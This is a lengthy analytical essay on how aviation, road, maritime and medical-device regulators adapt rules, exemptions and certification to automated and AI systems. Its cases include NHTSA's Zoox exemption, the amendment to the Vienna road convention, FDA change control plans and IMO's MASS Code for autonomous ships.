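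The argument from purpose is strong here because people are not very good at spotting other aircraft. Australian air-safety investigators concluded in 1991 that pilots who have no warning of other traffic often fail to see it in time. A sensor that detects more aircraft than a pilot does would better serve the rule's purpose.

Even so, regulators have mostly avoided stretching "see" to cover machines. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, introduced the separate term "detect and avoid", which it defines as the capability to "see, sense or detect" conflicting traffic and respond to it. The FAA has relied on waivers for particular operations, and in August 2025 it proposed new rules for drones flown beyond the operator's sight.

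The FAA's 2016 rules for small drones leave even less room for reinterpretation than the word "see" in the general rule. They require the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone with vision "unaided by any device other than corrective lenses", which excludes cameras.

### Why the road convention needed an amendment

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, defines the driver as a person, and calls for that person to be physically and mentally fit. In 2013 vehicle manufacturers were already worried about the driver's duty to be able to control the vehicle "at all times" (GlobalAutoRegs, *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic*, 2013). The dispute then was about driver assistance, with a human still at the wheel.

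States first tried to agree on how to interpret the existing treaties. In March 2017, the UN road safety forum discussed a draft "common understanding" of the 1968 convention and its 1949 predecessor, according to NRSO's *Working Document on Automated Driving 2017* (2017). But by 2020, eight governments, including France, Sweden and Russia, had proposed an amendment to give greater legal certainty.

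The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) contains the new article 34 bis. Under this article, the requirement for a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on its operation. Because the article does not call the software a driver, states did not have to work out how a program could be physically fit, or whether every other duty of a driver had passed to it.

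The amendment took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* in the Dutch treaty database, Verdragenbank. Its effect is limited to the territory of the state whose rules the vehicle meets, so it did not make the law uniform. No state has to admit an automated vehicle just because a neighbour has done so.

The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) states the British government's view that both conventions were already flexible enough and calls the amendment "merely clarificatory". The 1949 convention, which also requires a driver, remains unchanged because its parties have not pressed for an amendment, so countries that rely on it for automated vehicles still depend on a generous reading.

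Technical rules have become more explicit. UN News (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted a regulation in June requiring automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The forum also amended roughly 90 existing vehicle regulations to clarify how they apply.

### Whether a master may be ashore

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each ship to be "in the charge of a master and officers" with suitable qualifications, but it does not specify where the master must be. Some national definitions are just as open. British merchant shipping law, for example, defines a master as someone who has command or charge of the ship. On this reading, "master" is a role that a person in a remote operations centre can fill if they actually have command.

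Opponents reply that the surrounding duties assume that people are on board. The same convention obliges a master to help people in danger at sea, and the training convention, STCW, applies to seafarers "serving on board". STCW also requires officers in charge of a navigational watch to be "physically present" on the bridge or in a directly associated place. Reading "master" to include someone ashore would not allow these officers to work ashore. It could also put the remote master outside STCW, which is meant to guarantee a master's competence, much as NHTSA's reading allowed a driver that had not passed a driving test.

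The Comité Maritime International, which brings together national maritime law associations, began surveying its members on uncrewed ships in 2017, and they disagreed about whether a ship's master could work remotely. An IMO working group concluded in 2023 that an autonomous ship should have a human master, who might not need to be on board. That supports the wider reading of "master", but it does not change the STCW clause about the bridge.

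### The case for and against reinterpretation

The most obvious advantage of reinterpretation is speed. NHTSA answered Google in twelve weeks, while the amendment to the road convention took effect just over two years after the revised proposal of July 2020, which followed years of discussion. NHTSA acknowledged in its letter that rulemaking can be ill-suited as a first response to fast-moving technology. But the speed is partly an illusion, since on many points NHTSA told Google to wait for a rulemaking or seek an exemption.

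Reinterpretation also keeps existing tests, court decisions and habits in use, and it avoids imposing new rules on ordinary vehicles and ships because of a machine they lack. A carefully drafted amendment can do much of this too. In its 2022 amendments, NHTSA kept the existing wording wherever it could and aimed to maintain the same level of crash protection. Most commenters wanted any changes kept simple.

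The argument from purpose is more persuasive. Many US standards specify hardware that suited the technology of the 1970s or 1980s, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Reading them strictly can mean requiring a pedal that no longer protects anyone. But people can disagree about purpose. In 2016 NHTSA suggested that Google reconsider its view that a pedal would never be needed. If the agency had interpreted the standard as not requiring a foot control, it would have settled that disagreement in a letter to one company.

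The main democratic objection is that officials may make policy under the name of interpretation, without lawmakers or public comment. The limits NHTSA set itself partly answer this objection, since they kept Google from getting the reading it wanted on brakes. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016), Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx also stressed that manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles safe. Rulemaking gives outsiders more of a say. The 2022 rule drew 45 comments, some of which led NHTSA to drop or change provisions. But rulemaking doesn't end suspicion of favouritism, which Carter (2026) expresses in the headline *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*.

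Uncertainty is the stronger practical objection to reinterpretation. NHTSA limited its letter to the facts Google had described and reserved the right to revise or revoke it, so a company could hardly rely on it when deciding whether to build a factory. For ships and international road traffic, differing national readings add to the risk. Defenders of reinterpretation can fairly point out that article 34 bis also allows national differences, but under that article a manufacturer at least knows which country's rules to check.

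### When a word can stretch

These cases suggest testing a rule by replacing the human in it with "whatever does the job" and seeing whether the rule still states something an inspector could check.

A rule that requires a result can usually cover a machine as written. For example, a car must stop within a set distance whether a foot or an electronic signal applies the brakes. But a rule that refers to the human body, such as one requiring a foot control, unaided vision or physical presence on a ship's bridge, needs an amendment or special permission. Interpreting such a rule by its purpose does not remove that need, however sensible the alternative, because it would mean ignoring words in the text.

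Rules about skill are harder to apply to machines. "Ordinary practice of seamen" and "competent human driver" can both serve as standards of comparison for software, but only if somebody can measure the skill. Otherwise the authority accepts a new reading without knowing whether the machine satisfies it, as NHTSA did with the rear-view mirrors.

Even when a rule's wording can cover a machine, two more checks are needed. The first is whether the rule also protects the human it refers to, like the person in the left front seat with no belt on. The second is whether other people rely on the old meaning, like the crew of the second ship in the fog. In either case, a reading that works for the machine can make someone else less safe.

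Rule 5 passes only part of this test. A camera that helps a sailor requires no new reading of the rule. If the camera replaces the sailor, "sight and hearing" can perhaps stretch to cover it, but nobody can verify that it complies until an authority decides how early an electronic look-out must detect a small boat. Setting that figure in effect creates a new rule, even if the authority calls it an interpretation.

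## Approving AI case by case

Until a rule such as the foot-brake requirement is amended, a company can ask the regulator to approve a single product or operation without changing the general rule. Shipping, road transport and aviation all have procedures for this, most of which predate the AI systems they now cover. The regulator usually compares the new arrangement with one it already accepts as safe, so its decision depends heavily on which arrangement it chooses for comparison.

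### Equivalents and exemptions at sea

SOLAS treats equivalents separately from exemptions. Where the convention requires a particular fitting or arrangement, a flag state may accept another if trials or other evidence show that it is "at least as effective". The flag state must report the details to IMO, which passes them to other governments.

A flag state may exempt a ship with "features of a novel kind" from rules on construction, fire protection, life-saving equipment and radio if those rules would seriously impede research into the features. The ship must still be safe enough for its intended service, and the countries it visits must find its safety arrangements acceptable. A separate clause allows partial exemptions from navigation rules on short, sheltered or otherwise easy routes, but the flag state must first consider the effect on other ships. An exemption certificate expires with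 the safety certificate it accompanies, which lasts at most five years for a cargo ship.

These clauses do not apply to the look-out rule, Rule 5, because it is part of COLREG. That treaty lets a government approve "the closest possible compliance" for unusual ships, but only for lights, shapes and sound signals. A flag state that wants to accept cameras instead of a sailor therefore has no equivalence clause to rely on.

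Under IMO's 2013 guidelines on alternatives and equivalents, a shipowner seeking approval describes the design and the rules it departs from, identifies the hazards, agrees with the flag state on how to judge the result, and then submits analyses and tests of the finished design. Norway's maritime authority based its 2020 guidance for automated ships on this process. The authority also asks for a concept of operations, which sets out where the ship will sail and who or what will perform each function.

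Norway's best-known case is the Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship that carries fertiliser from Herøya to Brevik. It stays in Norwegian waters, so Norway does not need another government's consent to approve it. Kongsberg, the ship's technology supplier, says the ship is trained with machine learning. Kongsberg originally planned for the ship to move to remote operation in 2019 and be capable of full autonomy from 2020.

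Progress has been much slower. The shipping company DFDS tested loading and unloading in December 2020 and the ship's stability at sea a year later. After some adjustments, the Norwegian authority approved the ship for operation. Kongsberg Maritime described a two-year test period that was supposed to end with certification as an autonomous ship. Kongsberg later reported that people were still on the bridge at all times, as the law requires. The crew had fallen from five to three, and the plan was to cut it to two once the technician moved ashore.

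The authority has in effect been approving the removal of crew jobs one at a time. In a 2024 trial, one chief engineer in a remote operations centre monitored the machinery of the Yara Birkeland and two electric barges. According to Kongsberg, the authority and the classification society DNV were to oversee a test period before full approval. If the arrangement fails, the owner can send the engineer back to sea, which is much easier than restoring a whole crew.

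### A robotaxi without a brake pedal

In the United States, the usual route for a car that cannot meet a federal standard is an exemption under Part 555 of the vehicle regulations. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds: economic hardship for a small manufacturer, trying out a new safety feature, trying out a low-emission vehicle, and overall safety at least equal to that of a compliant vehicle. Hardship exemptions last up to three years. The others last up to two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

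An applicant relying on overall safety must explain how the vehicle differs from a compliant one, supply test results and show that an exemption would be in the public interest. NHTSA suggests, but does not require, that the applicant also describe the automated driving system, including its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed to work in), its safety record and the work of any remote staff.

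Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, applied on this ground on 22 August 2025. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors, and its software uses neural networks to recognise other road users and predict their movements. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) records that the company asked for relief from parts of eight standards and attached nine appendices. NHTSA asked further questions, published redacted versions of the documents and opened a 30-day comment period, which drew 120 comments.

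NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption for two years from 31 July 2026. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year and, subject to state and local approvals, charge for rides. The trade publication Carrier Management (2026) reports that Zoox cannot sell the vehicles to the public, must keep its remote operators in the United States and must publish maps of where the vehicles run. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists further conditions:

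- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight on their own.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report every month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the automated system disengaged.
- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk.

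NHTSA put many of these terms in an "operational authorization", which it can update without reopening the exemption. NHTSA (2025) had told manufacturers that it would set such terms by letter so that it could adjust its oversight as the driving software changed.

The two-year limit applies to manufacturing. Vehicles already on the road when it expires may stay there, but they remain subject to the exemption's terms for as long as they are in service. If Zoox applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires, it continues until NHTSA decides. NHTSA can also end the exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the company obtained it with false information, and anyone may petition the agency to end it.

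NHTSA's finding of equal safety covers matters such as stopping distance, but not how well the software drives, which still has no federal standard. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. The conditions on weather, reporting and remote staff partly make up for this.

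### Special conditions in aviation

The FAA approves the design of each aircraft type before anyone may sell it for normal use. If a design has a novel feature that the airworthiness rules do not adequately address, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra safety standards for that design. They differ from exemptions, which remove requirements. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2011), for example, covers a single side-facing seat in an Embraer jet, a feature that the drafters of the rules for small aircraft had not foreseen.

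The manufacturer describes the feature, the FAA sets the conditions it considers necessary for a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules, and the manufacturer then has to show that the design meets them. The conditions don't expire, because they become part of the basis on which the FAA certified the design. They can also apply to other models. Under the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017), which deals with the security of electronic systems on two Learjet models, the same conditions would apply to another model with the same feature.

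A regulator can make a finding of an equivalent level of safety for a design that does not literally comply with an existing rule. If a rule requires a separate warning light and a manufacturer wants to put the warning on a screen instead, the manufacturer must show that another feature of the design, perhaps an added alarm, makes up for the missing light. The finding holds only while that feature remains in the design.

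Garmin's Autoland, which lands a light aircraft when the pilot cannot, shows how far automation can go within this system. AINonline's *Garmin Autoland Certified in Piper M600* (2020) reports that the FAA first certified it in May 2020. Certification in the Daher TBM 940 and the Cirrus Vision Jet followed within months. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015) had already set requirements for the Vision Jet's automatic throttle. Autoland also has to control the engine, so the FAA had dealt with part of the problem five years in advance.

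Autoland may act only in an emergency. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, someone on board can activate it, or it can activate itself after erratic flying or an emergency descent if the pilot does not respond to its checks. The system then picks an airport by runway size, distance, fuel, terrain and weather, according to *Emergency Autoland* from EASA, the European aviation regulator. It avoids the busiest class of US airport. Judging by published descriptions, Autoland has no learned components. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* lists some of its fixed triggers in the Piper, such as a wing-levelling mode staying engaged for two minutes.

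Certifying the aircraft left other regulatory issues to resolve. Avionics News (2021) quotes a project member as saying that the US communications regulator had to find a way to authorise test transmissions by an automated voice on the emergency frequency. Air traffic guidance also had to change because it had not allowed for an automated system declaring an emergency.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

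Aircraft and ships change slowly compared with a learned component, which its maker may want to retrain several times a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve predetermined change control plans, which cover a range of future changes in advance. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

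The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA judges the plan by the same legal standard as the device, which for most AI devices is "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. Changes must keep the device within its intended use. The plan has no fixed expiry date, but the manufacturer must make a new submission to change it significantly.

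Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. On a sealed test set of 1,000 scans, 200 of which show bleeding, the approved version finds 184 of the bleeds and raises 80 false alarms. The plan lets the company retrain the network on scans from more makes of scanner. Each new version must find at least 184 bleeds and raise no more than 80 false alarms, with no marked drop in performance for any age group or make of scanner.

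The company retrains the network on scans from two new makes of scanner. The new version finds 188 bleeds with 72 false alarms and passes the checks on each group. The plan covers this change, so the company documents it, tells its users and releases it without asking the FDA.

The plan does not allow the company to release a version that finds 190 bleeds but raises 104 false alarms, even though it allows the retraining that produced that version. The company then decides to let hospitals send patients home without a radiologist's review if the software finds nothing. This change falls outside the plan, however well the software performs, because it turns a tool for sorting a queue into one that rules out disease. The company must make a new submission.

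The FDA's method sets firmer limits than NHTSA's operational authorizations. Before a medical device company knows how a new version will perform, it commits to the standards that version must meet. NHTSA can expand what Zoox may do as the technology develops, which suits a service whose next step is hard to predict, but the agency is then judging results it has already seen.

US law also requires a competitor claiming equivalence to the brain-scan software to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, without the changes made under the plan. Otherwise, each product could be a little worse than the last and still count as equivalent.

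### Safer than what?

The baseline for Autoland is unusually easy to beat. If the pilot is unconscious and no passenger can fly, the likely alternative is a crash, so even a system that sometimes failed would save lives. The same evidence would be far from sufficient for an airline that wanted to replace a healthy pilot. For Zoox, NHTSA's baseline was a car that meets the standards, which includes little about the person who would be driving it.

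When software replaces a person, the regulator has to decide which person to compare it with. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles on average, while those who are sober, rested and attentive cause 60. A robotaxi that causes 80 is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one. The average is a reasonable baseline for estimating the effect on the city's total crashes if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers. But a passenger who would otherwise ride with a careful taxi driver would be at greater risk in the robotaxi.

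The Danish study of electronic look-outs used the average human look-out as its baseline, while the UN's 2026 regulation on automated driving uses a competent human driver. A competent human is usually the better baseline for a permanent replacement, because safety rules already try to exclude drunk drivers and untrained sailors. Including their mistakes in the baseline would lower the standard the machine has to meet.

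A third possible baseline is a human assisted by a machine. A camera system might detect more boats than an unaided sailor but fewer than a sailor who also has the cameras. Replacing the sailor with cameras then looks like an improvement over the sailor alone, even though the ship would be safer with both. Applicants can fairly object that the law does not require their competitors to install cameras. But where most ships already carry such equipment, a comparison with an unaided sailor is out of date.

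### New failures behind a good average

A system can match the baseline overall and still fail in ways that people rarely do. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement" and with other emergency services. Carrier Management reports that Zoox then recalled all 105 vehicles in its fleet because the software might not detect heavy smoke. Other companies' robotaxis have driven around stopped school buses and frozen at busy intersections.

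Suppose ordinary cars have 100 injury crashes a year on certain streets, and the robotaxis that replace them have 70 of familiar kinds plus 20 in smoke near fires. The total falls to 90, which would pass a test of overall safety, but firefighters now face a danger they hardly faced before. Zoox applied on a ground that concerns the vehicle's "overall safety level", so in principle a gain in one area can offset a loss in another. An applicant testing a new safety feature must instead show that the feature itself is at least as safe as the standard requires.

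Shared software makes this worse because one fault could affect every Zoox vehicle that meets the same conditions, while human drivers who misjudge smoke mostly do so one at a time. A fleet of 105 vehicles is also far too small to prove a very low rate of serious crashes, so a rare failure may not appear until the fleet has grown.

The remedy is to require a separate comparison for each important hazard as well as an overall one. For a ship's look-out, these comparisons would include a test of hearing. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) notes that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or radio calls. A study that measured only how early each look-out detected a boat would miss this limitation.

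### When exemptions turn into a rule

Once a regulator copies the same conditions from one approval to the next, it has a general policy that it has never put through the process for making rules. This repetition is a better sign of a new rule than any particular number of exemptions. In aviation, for example, FAA's *Special Conditions* (2016) deals with outside access to the electronic systems of a Beechcraft jet, and the Learjet conditions of the following year deal with access from inside the aircraft. The FAA issued many more like them before it proposed general cybersecurity rules in 2024, partly to end the repetition.

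NHTSA is moving faster. Seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption are on its list of standards to rewrite, and NHTSA expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes. But a car that needs no exemption would also not be subject to an exemption's conditions, including the cap on numbers, the weather limits and the monthly reports. NHTSA would keep its general powers over defects and recalls, but unless standards for automated driving are ready by then, it will have removed its most detailed controls before it can replace them.

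Tesla is already trying to do without an exemption. It certified that its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, meets every applicable standard, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, contrasts this with Zoox, which asked for an exemption first. If Tesla's interpretation holds up in the audit, other companies will have little reason to spend eleven months applying for an exemption that comes with a cap and a list of conditions.

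### Whether regulators learn from exemptions

Supporters of case-by-case approval argue that good rules need experience, and that limited approvals are the safest way to get it. Anyone writing a robotaxi standard before robotaxis were on the road would have had to guess at the problem with smoke. MEMA (2026), a vehicle suppliers' trade group, noted in its comments on Zoox that the law allows exemptions to make field evaluation of new safety features easier. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process an appropriate way to accommodate new technology "when properly administered". Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway Safety objected in Axios that there is "no evidence yet" that autonomous vehicles are safe. A small fleet with strict reporting is one way to get that evidence, though it exposes other road users to the risk in the meantime.

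NHTSA's conditions for Zoox are a serious attempt to learn from an exemption. Baker Donelson reports that the agency required the reports expressly to collect data for a national standard. NHTSA could learn less from earlier exemptions. Nuro's small delivery vehicle, exempted in 2020, was not designed to carry passengers, according to Automotive Dive. General Motors sought permission for cars without steering wheels in 2022 but later abandoned its robotaxi plans.

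Zoox is not allowed to operate in adverse weather, so even good monthly reports cannot show how its vehicles would perform in snow. This restriction protects passengers now, but NHTSA will need other evidence before lifting it.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because outsiders cannot check a regulator's conclusions or learn from another company's mistakes without seeing the data. Zoox's application is public only in redacted form. Tesla has disclosed even less about the Cybercab. Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that NHTSA sent the company 21 questions and that the public version of Tesla's answer contains no information.

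## A supplementary code for autonomous ships

Under case-by-case approval, each flag state devises its own tests for an autonomous ship. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), gives flag states a shared set of tests and leaves the older treaties unchanged. Because the code is voluntary, its provisions mostly use the word "should", but a government can make them binding on ships that fly its flag.

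### When the code applies

The code covers cargo ships whose equipment allows autonomous or remote operation, and the remote operations centres that control them. It applies only if the flag state finds that compliance with other instruments is "impracticable or insufficient". Compliance is impracticable if a rule requires something an uncrewed ship cannot provide, such as the helmsperson in SOLAS regulation 24. It is insufficient if a ship could follow every existing rule and still be unsafe, for example because no rule covers the loss of a data link.

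If cameras only help a sailor on watch, the flag state may decide that neither finding is needed, in which case the code does not apply. A ship's legal status therefore depends on the flag state's judgement as well as on the ship's equipment.

The code does not cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft. It also excludes most ships that never leave home waters, because it follows the scope of SOLAS chapter I, which covers international voyages. It would cover the Yara Birkeland only if Norway chose to apply it. The resolution also invites governments to apply the code, as far as practicable, to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

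The code's first principle is to supplement other instruments and to cover autonomous operations only where those instruments don't adequately address them. An autonomous ship still has to meet the SOLAS treaty's rules on its hull, engines and fire safety, and it has no privilege over conventional ships. This approach spares the owners of conventional ships from new rules, but designers have to read two texts together. Where the texts conflict, SOLAS prevails because only the treaty is binding.

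### Three parts and the word "agent"

Part I sets out the code's purpose, scope and definitions. Part II contains principles for every ship under the code, including principles on certificates, risk assessment, software, staffing and maintenance. Part III has nine chapters on particular functions, such as navigation, connectivity and search and rescue. Each chapter states a goal and the functional requirements for reaching it, often with expected performances. The flag state can waive a chapter that is irrelevant to a particular ship.

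A ship can meet a functional requirement in Part III by satisfying all the expected performances. Alternatively, the flag state can confirm that some of the design already complies with existing IMO instruments and apply the expected performances only to the rest. A conventional fire pump on an autonomous ship therefore doesn't need a new justification.

The code defines an "agent" as "a human or software" responsible for performing or supervising control actions. This avoids the difficulty NHTSA had with "driver". The drafters did not have to pretend that a program was a sailor, because the code starts with the function and then asks who or what performs it. For each phase of a voyage, the ship's official record shows which agent performs each function, which agent supervises, and where both are. The entries for an uncrewed ship might look like this:

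| Voyage phase | Function | Agent | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Steering | Remote operator, ashore | Master, ashore |
| Open sea | Collision avoidance | Software, on board | Remote operator, ashore |
| Open sea | Stability monitoring | Software, on board | Separate software, on board |

The arrangement in the last row is possible because the code lets either a human operator or an independent function supervise the stability system. Software can therefore supervise other software, but a human master remains responsible for the whole ship.

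### Eight principles for software

Chapter 10 sets out eight principles: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability, and the prevention of unintended bias. Under proportionality, software needs an explicit operational design domain, and the owner may not use it beyond the purposes the flag state has approved. Reliability and robustness call for testing throughout the software's life. Accountability means an auditor can trace the software to the organisations that developed, deployed or operated it.

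The principles resemble those in general statements on AI ethics, but they apply to all software on the ship that supports the functions the code covers. The code, which its drafters meant to be technology neutral, does not use the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The same principles therefore apply to a hand-written autopilot and a neural network, although the evidence needed to satisfy them is very different.

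The code's provision on explainability is an example of the problem. It calls for software to be explainable "for all decision-making processes". Read strictly, this could exclude a neural network that detects boats, since nobody can fully explain why it missed a particular one. But according to the next sentence, the aim is for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its data sources. A flag state could accept good documentation and training on that basis.

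The code's principle on bias is a single sentence. For a look-out system, bias might mean that a detector trained mainly on ferries and container ships overlooks small wooden fishing boats. That is a serious safety issue, but the code does not specify how to measure it or how much difference in performance is acceptable. IMO calls Parts I and II prescriptive, but chapter 10 contains no requirement that a surveyor could check as definitely as the height of a guard rail.

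### One ship through approval

Suppose a company plans a 100-metre cargo ship, the Tern, to carry cement between ports in two neighbouring countries. Nobody will be on board at sea. Software will steer the ship and avoid collisions, using a neural network to find boats in camera images. A master and watch officers will work in a remote operations centre.

The company first writes a concept of operations, on which every later step depends. This document describes what the Tern will do, how people and software will share the work, and the ship's operational envelope, which is the set of limits within which the whole ship can operate safely. The limits might be waves of up to 3 m, a working data link and no more than ten other ships within six nautical miles.

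Each system on the ship also has its own operational design domain. If fog blinds the cameras but radar lets the Tern continue safely at a lower speed, the ship is in a "degraded state" and still within its envelope. If the data link then fails, the ship leaves the envelope and has to enter a fallback state, such as holding its position.

The company submits this document with a first risk assessment and a draft of the requirements the flag state will use to judge the ship. A full risk assessment follows. The benchmark is the safety expected of a conventional ship. The company must consider both single failures and events that could disable several systems at once. On the Tern, one electrical fault might cut power to both the cameras and the data link, so the company gives them separate supplies. The code sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk and defines an intolerable risk only as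 one that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

The company also prepares a regulatory gap analysis, a version of IMO's scoping exercise for a single ship. The analysis lists each rule the Tern departs from, describes the alternative and uses the risk assessment to justify treating it as equivalent. For regulation 24, the company might explain that an officer ashore can take over the steering immediately. The company needs a search and rescue plan too, with rescue equipment that works without a crew, a safe place for survivors and a way for them to talk to the remote operations centre.

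Testing has to include faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states. The company may use simulation but must also carry out full-scale trials, and remote operators have to take part in realistic trials. Under the adopted text, the flag state can issue provisional certificates for the trials, limited to a set period and area, with extra protection such as a temporary crew. In earlier discussions, IMO had recorded uncertainty about whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates.

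If the trials succeed, the flag state or an organisation acting for it surveys the Tern and issues a MASS Safety Certificate. The attached record includes the concept of operations, the division of tasks, the gap analysis and a list of approved remote operations centres, so an inspector in a foreign port can see the authorised departures from the rules in one place. The remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates.

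Later changes can reopen the approval. If the company adds a second ship to the same centre, the flag state may have to review its original assumptions. If the company retrains the boat detector, it has to re-evaluate the concept of operations. The code has no equivalent of the FDA's predetermined change control plans, so it offers no standard way to approve a series of retrained versions in advance.

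The code lists effects on compatibility, security and stability as examples of reasons for another survey after a software update. A retrained detector might have none of these effects and still miss more small boats than the old one. The list is open-ended, so a flag state can add loss of accuracy, and would be wise to.

### Old words in the new code

The STCW convention requires watch officers to be on the bridge or in a directly associated place. The new code lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as such a place, or as part of the machinery space, so that the convention's watchkeeping provisions can also apply to people ashore. The Tern's officers could then meet the requirement while working in an office block 100 km from the ship.

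NHTSA attempted the same kind of reinterpretation with "driver", but here an international committee has endorsed the reading. However, a voluntary code cannot amend a binding convention, so another government could still insist that STCW requires an officer on the ship.

One delegation raised this concern in May. According to IMO's report of the session, the delegation argued that the provision should not change existing watchkeeping requirements, and that there was too little experience with remote operations centres to decide whether they could count as part of a ship. The working group kept the provision anyway.

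The reading at least preserves the purpose of STCW. The code calls for remote operators to have qualifications no lower than those in the convention, plus training in remote operation, which addresses the worry that officers ashore would not have their competence tested. A flag state may also count remote work as sea service when it renews an officer's certificate. This is a larger step, because an officer could eventually keep a seagoing qualification without going to sea.

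The look-out rule remains a problem because the code calls for compliance with COLREG as it stands. The Tern's owner still depends on a generous reading of "by sight and hearing". Meeting the code's requirement for adequate situational awareness would support that reading but wouldn't prove it correct.

### Autonomy under human oversight

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice under the code. The advanced draft Friedman used defined autonomous systems as working without human intervention, but another chapter required human oversight and control. The adopted text also does both, and adds that the people in charge should always be able and prepared to take over.

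The two requirements are compatible if "autonomous" describes how a system reaches a decision and "oversight" describes who watches it. The Tern's software can choose a course without consulting anyone while an officer monitors it and is ready to intervene. Kei (2026), a vice president of the American classification society ABS, takes a similar view in *MASS Momentum*, calling autonomy "a continuum that still relies on human involvement, whether onboard or ashore".

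Friedman is still right that, in practice, the code does not allow shipping without human supervision, because it requires someone to be ready to take over the ship.

The adopted code weakens two of her supporting arguments. She takes the rules on minimum staffing to require people on board, but the code lets remote operators fill those posts. She also finds it unclear whether a remote operations centre could run without people, but the code defines a remote operator as "a qualified person" and calls for enough qualified staff at each centre. Software ashore may still perform some of the ship's functions.

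### Fit with the law of the sea

The code's preamble requires autonomous ships to conform to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Friedman points out that a technical committee wrote the code, and she identifies two legal questions that it does not examine in depth.

The first concerns innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a country's territorial sea without threatening its peace, good order or security. Collecting information that harms the country's security, or interfering with its communications, is not innocent. Friedman worries that an autonomous ship might do either by accident. The Tern's cameras would record a naval base on the coast just as they would a fishing boat, and the code calls for the ship to store detailed operating data.

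But the convention refers to acts "aimed at" gathering such information or causing such interference, which seems to exclude accidents. Conventional ships also carry radar and voyage recorders. Still, a coastal state may see a difference when a foreign ship sends live video to an office abroad. The resolution urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply with the code, but recognises that governments may need additional safety measures in their own jurisdictions. At the May session, one state restated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

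The second question is whether a spill caused directly by software counts as pollution, which the convention defines in terms of what humans put into the sea. Friedman suggests that it might not. Such a spill seems likely to count, because the definition covers indirect human action, and people own the ship, install its software and send it to sea. As she acknowledges, the convention separately obliges states to prevent pollution from vessels. She adds that keeping humans in control might help resolve the problem.

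### Who pays after an accident

If the Tern sinks a fishing boat because its detector failed, the victims might sue the shipowner, the software supplier or the company running the remote operations centre. The code makes the master responsible for safe operation and requires records that would help investigators, but it does not settle who must pay. The state that reiterated its control over entry also wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy, which would let victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. The adopted preamble does not mention liability.

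IMO can reasonably leave liability to its Legal Committee, which has a separate road map for autonomous ships. But owners and insurers need to know who would be liable before the first serious accident, and a road map does not settle that. Until governments agree on common rules, liability will depend on existing conventions and national law. Fault could be particularly hard to prove if a neural network made the mistake and nobody can show what the supplier should have done differently.

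### Uneven practice and limited capacity

Flag states have wide discretion under the code. They decide whether it applies, agree on the criteria for judging each ship, waive chapters and choose whether to treat a remote operations centre as a place associated with the bridge. They may also accept a different approval process. If one centre operated the Tern and a similar ship under another flag, one government might accept the centre as such a place while the other refused, although the same officers used the same screens for both ships.

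The standard certificates and records make such differences easier to see. Defenders of the code can also argue that some variation is useful in a trial period, because IMO can compare the results before it writes binding rules. But IMO can do this only if governments report their decisions and the reasons for them. The variation also exposes crews on nearby ships to a risk they did not choose.

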